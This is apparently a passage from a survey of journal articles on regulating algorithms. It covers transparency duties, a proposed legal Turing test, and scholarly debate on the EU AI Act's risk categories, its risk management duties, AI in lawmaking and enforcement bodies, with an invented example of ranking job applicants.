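- **Testing.** A program that detects skin cancer may do worse on darker skin if its developers used mostly pictures of white skin.
- **The decision model.** Removing ethnicity from the data may not prevent discrimination, because an algorithm can infer it from something like a home address.

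Buiten used "transparency" to mean tracing how particular factors led to an outcome in a specific case. A rejected job applicant would want to know which factors mattered most, whether changing one would have changed the result, and why a similar applicant got the job. A law could require producers to reveal an algorithm's data, its decision model or its results. The data and results are easier to provide than the model. An investigator can also change one detail, such as the applicant's sex, and see whether the result changes.

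The decision model is harder to explain, especially as it becomes more complex. Even the source code gives only a snapshot of a system that keeps learning. Buiten therefore wanted any requirement to be technically feasible for producers. Explanations take engineering time, which may especially burden small companies. Simpler models that people can interpret may also be less accurate.

An explanation must also be useful to whoever receives it. In a negligence case, the injured person normally has to show that the defendant owed and breached a duty of care, and that the breach caused the harm. The harmful result alone does not show where the fault lay. A court would need information about the data and the decision model, and the judge would need enough technical knowledge to understand it. Buiten also thought that the law would have to specify the required information in advance, since a court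 can't ask an algorithm to refine its explanation as it can a human witness.

So the information that is easiest to provide is not enough in negligence cases, but discrimination cases are more promising. In some American employment cases, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or sex can shift the burden of proof to the employer. A similar rule for algorithms would let people rely on results without first explaining the decision model.

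Buiten wanted transparency rules to depend on context and on the risks to safety, fairness and privacy. An algorithm that helps decide on loans, jobs or parole would need more explanation than one that recommends films. She thought lawmakers might have to limit the use of algorithms that cannot be usefully explained. She did not say how to weigh a better explanation against lower accuracy, so her article is more useful as a list of questions for people drafting a law than as a proposal for a specific rule.

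### Algorithms as regulators in 2022

By 2022 the journal was also publishing articles on algorithms that governments use to regulate people. *Artificial Intelligence Risks and Algorithmic Regulation* (Fortes, Baquero and Restrepo Amariles, 2022) introduced a symposium of articles from a December 2021 conference at HEC Paris, Alemanno's school. Pablo Baquero and David Restrepo Amariles both worked there, and Restrepo Amariles had been on the journal's editorial board in 2019. Pedro Fortes was at a university in Rio de Janeiro.

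Charly Derave, Nathan Genicot and Nina Hetmanska wrote about a system that the EU was preparing to screen travellers who don't need a visa, at a time when it was also promoting "trustworthy" AI. The system would use an algorithm to compare applicants with risk profiles based on details such as age, nationality, education and occupation. The three thought that the governing regulation described the algorithm and the "risks" too vaguely, and that the system was likely to discriminate against some protected groups.

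Paolo Cavaliere and Graziella Romeo were more hopeful, arguing that algorithms could strengthen democracy by improving the results of public policy, as long as parliaments could scrutinise the algorithms and people could challenge their decisions. The border system is a difficult case for their argument, because critics complained that the public could not see why it treated someone as a risk. In the remaining article, Siddharth de Souza wanted designers of legal technology to work with the people who would use it, and warned against tools built mainly for speed and low cost.

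Fortes and his co-editors proposed a "prudential" test for automated systems that support legal decisions. They adapted it from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with hidden participants and tries to work out who they are. In the legal version, an impartial spectator asks legal questions and tries to tell a trained lawyer from a layperson. A machine then takes the lawyer's place, and its engineers try to make it appear to think like a lawyer.

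The three authors wanted such systems to make evidence-based, justifiable, reasonable and prudent decisions. By prudence they meant the practical judgment of a good judge, including patience, modesty and a willingness to compromise. They thought prudence would be very hard to program, and cited neural networks that had failed to learn the patience needed to protect Ms. Pac-Man from ghosts in the Atari game.

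The game is a poor way to check for most of these qualities. A spectator who sees only typed answers can judge whether they sound like a lawyer's, but can't tell whether the stated reasons produced the decision. Buiten's analysis of court cases suggests that someone appealing against a decision would need to know that.

Prudence also depends on what people expect of a judge. In nineteenth-century France the ideal judge only applied the words of the legal code, and Fortes and colleagues recognised that an engineer following that ideal would aim for a neutral, literal machine. An engineer who valued compromise would build something quite different. The test gives no way to choose between the two, and people who prefer a human judge might not accept even a machine that passed it.

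## Articles on the EU AI Act and on automated regulators, 2023 to 2026

In 2019 Miriam Buiten doubted in the journal that the term "AI" was precise enough to be the target of a law. By 2023 the EU was drafting such a law, the AI Act, and contributors to the journal were analysing it. They have mainly disagreed about whether the Act is really risk-based, meaning that its duties are stricter where the risk is higher, and whether it should be.

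The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring and harmful subliminal manipulation. Companies may sell "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medical devices, policing or recruitment, if they meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. Lighter transparency rules require that chatbot users know they are talking to a machine and that deepfakes carry a label. Most other systems have no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and include those behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

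The Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. The EU's advisory bodies and the national authorities had to be in place by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025). By then a board of member states was operating, but the Commission was still recruiting a panel of independent scientists.

### The duty to manage risk

Schuett (2023), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, analysed the drafts of Article 9, which requires the providers of high-risk systems to manage risk. He saw the article as a backup, because a provider could meet all the other requirements and still leave some risks in place. The process has four steps:

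1. The provider identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
3. If it is not, the provider changes the design, adds safeguards, or informs and trains users.
4. The provider then assesses the remaining risk. It repeats the process if necessary, and stops development if it can't reach an acceptable level.

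A provider whose language model produces abusive text might first retrain the model, then add a filter, and finally warn users. Schuett suggested that the more damage a risk could do, the harder providers should work to foresee it.

EU food law assigns risk assessment and risk management to separate institutions, but under the AI Act one company does much of both. Schuett thought that providers would have to weigh risks against benefits to decide which risks were acceptable, and he found no guidance on how to weigh them.

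The final Act still sets no numerical threshold for bias or loss of privacy, as Teichmann pointed out in 2026 in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. He compared the Act to a principle from safety regulation, under which a company reduces a risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. This principle is easier to apply to injuries from a machine than to discrimination, where people disagree about how much a given reduction is worth.

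### Ebers on the Act's categories

*Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) is the fullest criticism of how the legislators sorted risks. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, thinks that AI law should be risk-based but that important parts of the Act are not. He disclosed support from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, and described his research as independent. The trade body has an interest in lighter rules, but Ebers also criticised the Act for leaving out dangerous uses such as autonomous weapons.

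Ebers argued that a risk-based law has to compare the harm a technology may do with its benefits, including what people lose by not using it. His main example was medical AI, where developers face the trade-off between accuracy and explanation that Buiten had described. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it. Ebers found it unclear whether the AI Act, which can apply to the same device, also allows this.

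Schuett had read the draft as requiring such a comparison before a provider could call a risk acceptable. The final Act also requires the Commission to consider benefits when it adds a high-risk use. Since the Act does provide for considering benefits, Ebers's complaint is better understood as a demand for a separate test that gives them more weight.

Ebers makes a stronger case about the evidence behind the Act. The Act has criteria for adding high-risk uses later, but he found no EU document explaining how the legislators had applied them to choose the original list. The Commission had admitted that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation that included closed questions and suggested answers. The Parliament and the Council then proposed more bans and high-risk areas with little or no justification.

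Ebers concluded that the categories were a political compromise and "largely arbitrary". He drew on *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (2023), in which Grozdanovski and De Cooman wrote that the regulators had generally not been interested in statistics about harm. But legislators can have good reasons without statistics, such as Buiten's account of how hiring algorithms pick up bias.

The fixed list also classifies some systems oddly. In a listed field, even a tool that finds duplicate records can count as high-risk unless its provider shows that it is exempt. A robot that talks to elderly people in care may fall outside the strict rules because it isn't a medical device.

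Ebers also thought the definition of AI was too broad. It covers systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, decisions or other outputs, whether or not they keep learning after release. Predictable software in a high-risk field can therefore be subject to the same requirements as a machine-learning system whose behaviour is hard to foresee. Ebers thought the definition covered almost all software, but that seems exaggerated, since the Act's preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written entirely by people.

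Ebers objected that the rules on general-purpose models abandon the Act's own idea of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Both are very hard to estimate without knowing what people will use the model for. The Act instead presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Ebers pointed out that models below this threshold can be just as risky. He also attributed the figure to lobbying by France and Germany, which wanted to protect the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha. A developer can at least calculate the number of operations before release, which is harder with a direct measure of danger.

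Ebers believed the Commission could fix much of this without a new law. It can issue guidelines, revise the list of high-risk uses and change the computing threshold. Although it can't rewrite the definition of AI, it can explain how the duties apply to simpler software. For instance, the Act already requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risk and autonomy.

Guidelines would not solve the problem Ebers raised about fundamental rights. He argued that an act either violates a right or does not, whereas risk comes in degrees. Calculating risk for society as a whole can also hide severe harm to one person. The EU used product safety methods partly because it has power to regulate the internal market but no general power to harmonise human rights law. If Ebers is right, a more consistently risk-based Act might regulate products better but still protect rights badly. He accepted that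 risk-based law usually needs other rules alongside it, but most of his proposals would make the Act more risk-based.

### Vargas and De Gregorio on rights as the measure of risk

Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, offered an explanation for the lack of evidence that troubled Ebers. They argued that EU digital law judges risks by their effect on fundamental rights and democracy because digital harms are hard to measure scientifically. An inspector can measure air pollution in micrograms per cubic metre, but lost privacy and disinformation have no such unit. Vargas and De Gregorio found the same approach in EU data protection and online platform laws.

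Vargas and De Gregorio also saw a change in who makes the decisions. Food and medicine companies supply much of the data on their products, but public agencies play a decisive part before the products go on sale. Digital companies largely assess their own systems, and the authorities typically step in after harm or a breach. Regulators depend on what these companies disclose, because the companies control the data and know how the systems work. Vargas and De Gregorio saw the new laws as an attempt to limit this private power by making companies answer for their effects on people's rights.

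On this account, missing statistics are not necessarily a sign of careless lawmaking. Ebers cites Grozdanovski and De Cooman to show a fault in the Act, while Vargas and De Gregorio cite them to describe a different kind of regulation.

Their contrast with older law is too sharp, though. The dispute over Sunset Yellow was also partly about values, and some digital harms can be counted, such as the difference in how often men and women get job interviews. The old approach has not disappeared either. Teichmann treated the Act's bans as an application of the precautionary principle, and Vargas and De Gregorio accepted that the bans contain elements of it.

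A bigger weakness is that an assessor can use fundamental rights to decide what to look for but not how much interference to accept. Vargas and De Gregorio acknowledged that this uncertainty makes the law less predictable, that people's rights may suffer before anyone enforces the rules, and that companies have a lot of discretion. That discretion is awkward for a law meant to limit private power, because companies may gain influence by defining the risks they report.

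Alemanno's own work has a small place in this debate. Vargas and De Gregorio cited his 2007 paper on how European courts shaped the precautionary principle, as well as the introduction to the journal's 2016 special issue on emerging technologies. The journal has published both sides of the argument, so its choice of articles doesn't indicate his view of the Act.

### An illustration: ranking job applicants

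In an invented example, a company sells software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. An employer receives 1,000 applications, half of them from women, and interviews the 100 highest-ranked applicants. Only 35 are women, so a woman has a 7% chance of an interview and a man has a 13% chance.

Software that sifts CVs is on the Act's high-risk list. A tool that only deleted duplicate applications might qualify for an exemption, but ranking applicants directly affects the employer's choice, so the provider has to follow the risk-management process in Article 9. Suppose the provider retrains the system, and 500 women and 500 men then apply for 100 interviews. If women get 46 of them, their chance of an interview is 9.2%, against 10.8% for men. The Act does not specify whether that gap is acceptable, and the figures alone do not show whether the cause is discrimination or a difference in experience.

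Ebers would probably ask how the employer chose people before. If human recruiters had given women only 30 interviews, he would want the law to count the improvement as a benefit. He would also ask whether the system learns from data or uses a fixed formula, since he regards predictable software as less risky. But a predictable formula could still put women at a disadvantage, for example by deducting points for career breaks. Finally, he would point out that data protection law and the AI Act have different rules on explaining the result to a rejected applicant.

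Vargas and De Gregorio would be more likely to ask who measured the gap and whether a regulator could check the figures. The provider has the technical information, and an applicant may lose the job long before an authority investigates. The answers would help show whether the provider had done its work honestly. The provider could not use either approach to determine whether 46 interviews are enough.

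### AI in law-making

Parliaments and ministries also use AI. Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights?*, found that the Act largely overlooks the use of AI in lawmaking. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre approved an ordinance written with ChatGPT. EU officials use a system called Doris+ to help sort responses to public consultations, and Italy and Brazil use AI to group similarly worded amendments.

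Rangone and Megale worried that such sorting could make a minority opinion look like the majority's. Two amendments with similar wording can also have different effects, and officials might overlook one of them. They were less concerned about transcription and translation, for which they thought a public register of AI uses might be enough.

The Act's high-risk list covers some uses of AI in courts and elections, but does not mention drafting laws. The duties for general-purpose models begin when someone supplies a model commercially, so they might not apply to a parliament that builds its own. Publishers of AI-generated text on matters of public interest must normally disclose that AI generated it, but not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

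Rangone and Megale documented many uses of AI, but the harms they described were mostly hypothetical, so their article is better evidence of a gap in the Act than of damage to legislation. Ebers's demand for evidence would also apply to their proposals.

Rangone and Megale were also less optimistic than Ebers about updating the Act. The Commission can change which uses count as high-risk within the areas the Act already lists, but they doubted that law-making fits into any of those areas. To add a new area, the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

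Rangone and Megale preferred EU guidelines and voluntary codes of conduct over separate national rules, which could differ too much. But a voluntary code would do little to restrain a government that wanted to use a consultation system to play down opposition.

### Who enforces the Act

The authorities that apply the Act will have to settle many of these questions. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, described four bodies at EU level:

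- The AI Office, inside the Commission, oversees general-purpose models and helps to prepare the Commission's decisions, but issues no binding decisions itself.
- The AI Board has one representative from each member state and coordinates national authorities.
- The Advisory Forum brings in companies, civil society and academics.
- The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts, who can alert the Commission to a model with systemic risk.

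Novelli and colleagues questioned the need for both the forum and the panel. They were more worried that the board, unlike its counterpart in data protection, can't overrule a national authority. A government in a country where democracy was weakening might interpret the limits on facial recognition loosely, and the board could only advise against it.

At national level, they saw promise in a team of AI specialists within an existing regulator. Banking supervisors, for example, already have experience testing machine-learning models. A new agency could recruit people with the right skills, but would take longer to set up and might know less about particular industries.

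They also criticised an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. The provider of such a system does not have to comply until it significantly changes the design. In the recruitment example, an old ranking program could stay outside the rules while a new and possibly fairer competitor had to meet them.

### The special issue on automated regulators

A 2025 special issue, "Charting the Landscape of Automation of Regulatory Decision-Making", covered how public authorities use automation and how people can hold them to account for it. In the introduction, *New Regulatory Approaches under the EU’s Legislation on Digitalisation*, Hofmann (2025) counted the AI Act among some 122 EU laws on digital matters in force or in preparation.

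Herwig Hofmann, of the University of Luxembourg, saw three trends in these laws. EU bodies, national authorities and private organisations increasingly share the work of regulation. Companies have to keep and report much more detailed information. Authorities and companies have to make their databases work together. In finance, this could let supervisors follow market data almost continuously instead of waiting for reports.

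Juan Carlos Martinez wrote about AI in decisions where the law gives officials discretion and how to keep those decisions accountable. Jens-Peter Schneider and two co-authors examined how the EU's new data laws organise information sharing between linked systems. The subjects are related because an official who relies on data from another authority may not know how accurate it is. Hofmann thought a person must be able to examine how an automated decision came about. He also criticised the EU's main law on linking public databases for including so little on data quality.

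Hofmann's comments on technical standards bear on the question of acceptable risk. A company that follows the EU's official standards for high-risk systems can rely on them to show that it complies with the Act. Private organisations write these standards, and he warned of the danger when most of the expertise belongs to a few technology companies. If a standard set an acceptable gap between men and women in recruitment software, those companies could have considerable influence over how large that gap could be.

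The journal continued to publish on its older subjects. The contents page of the *Special Issue on Charting the Landscape of Automation of Regulatory Decision-Making* also lists articles on food safety, genetically modified organisms and carbon pricing for shipping.
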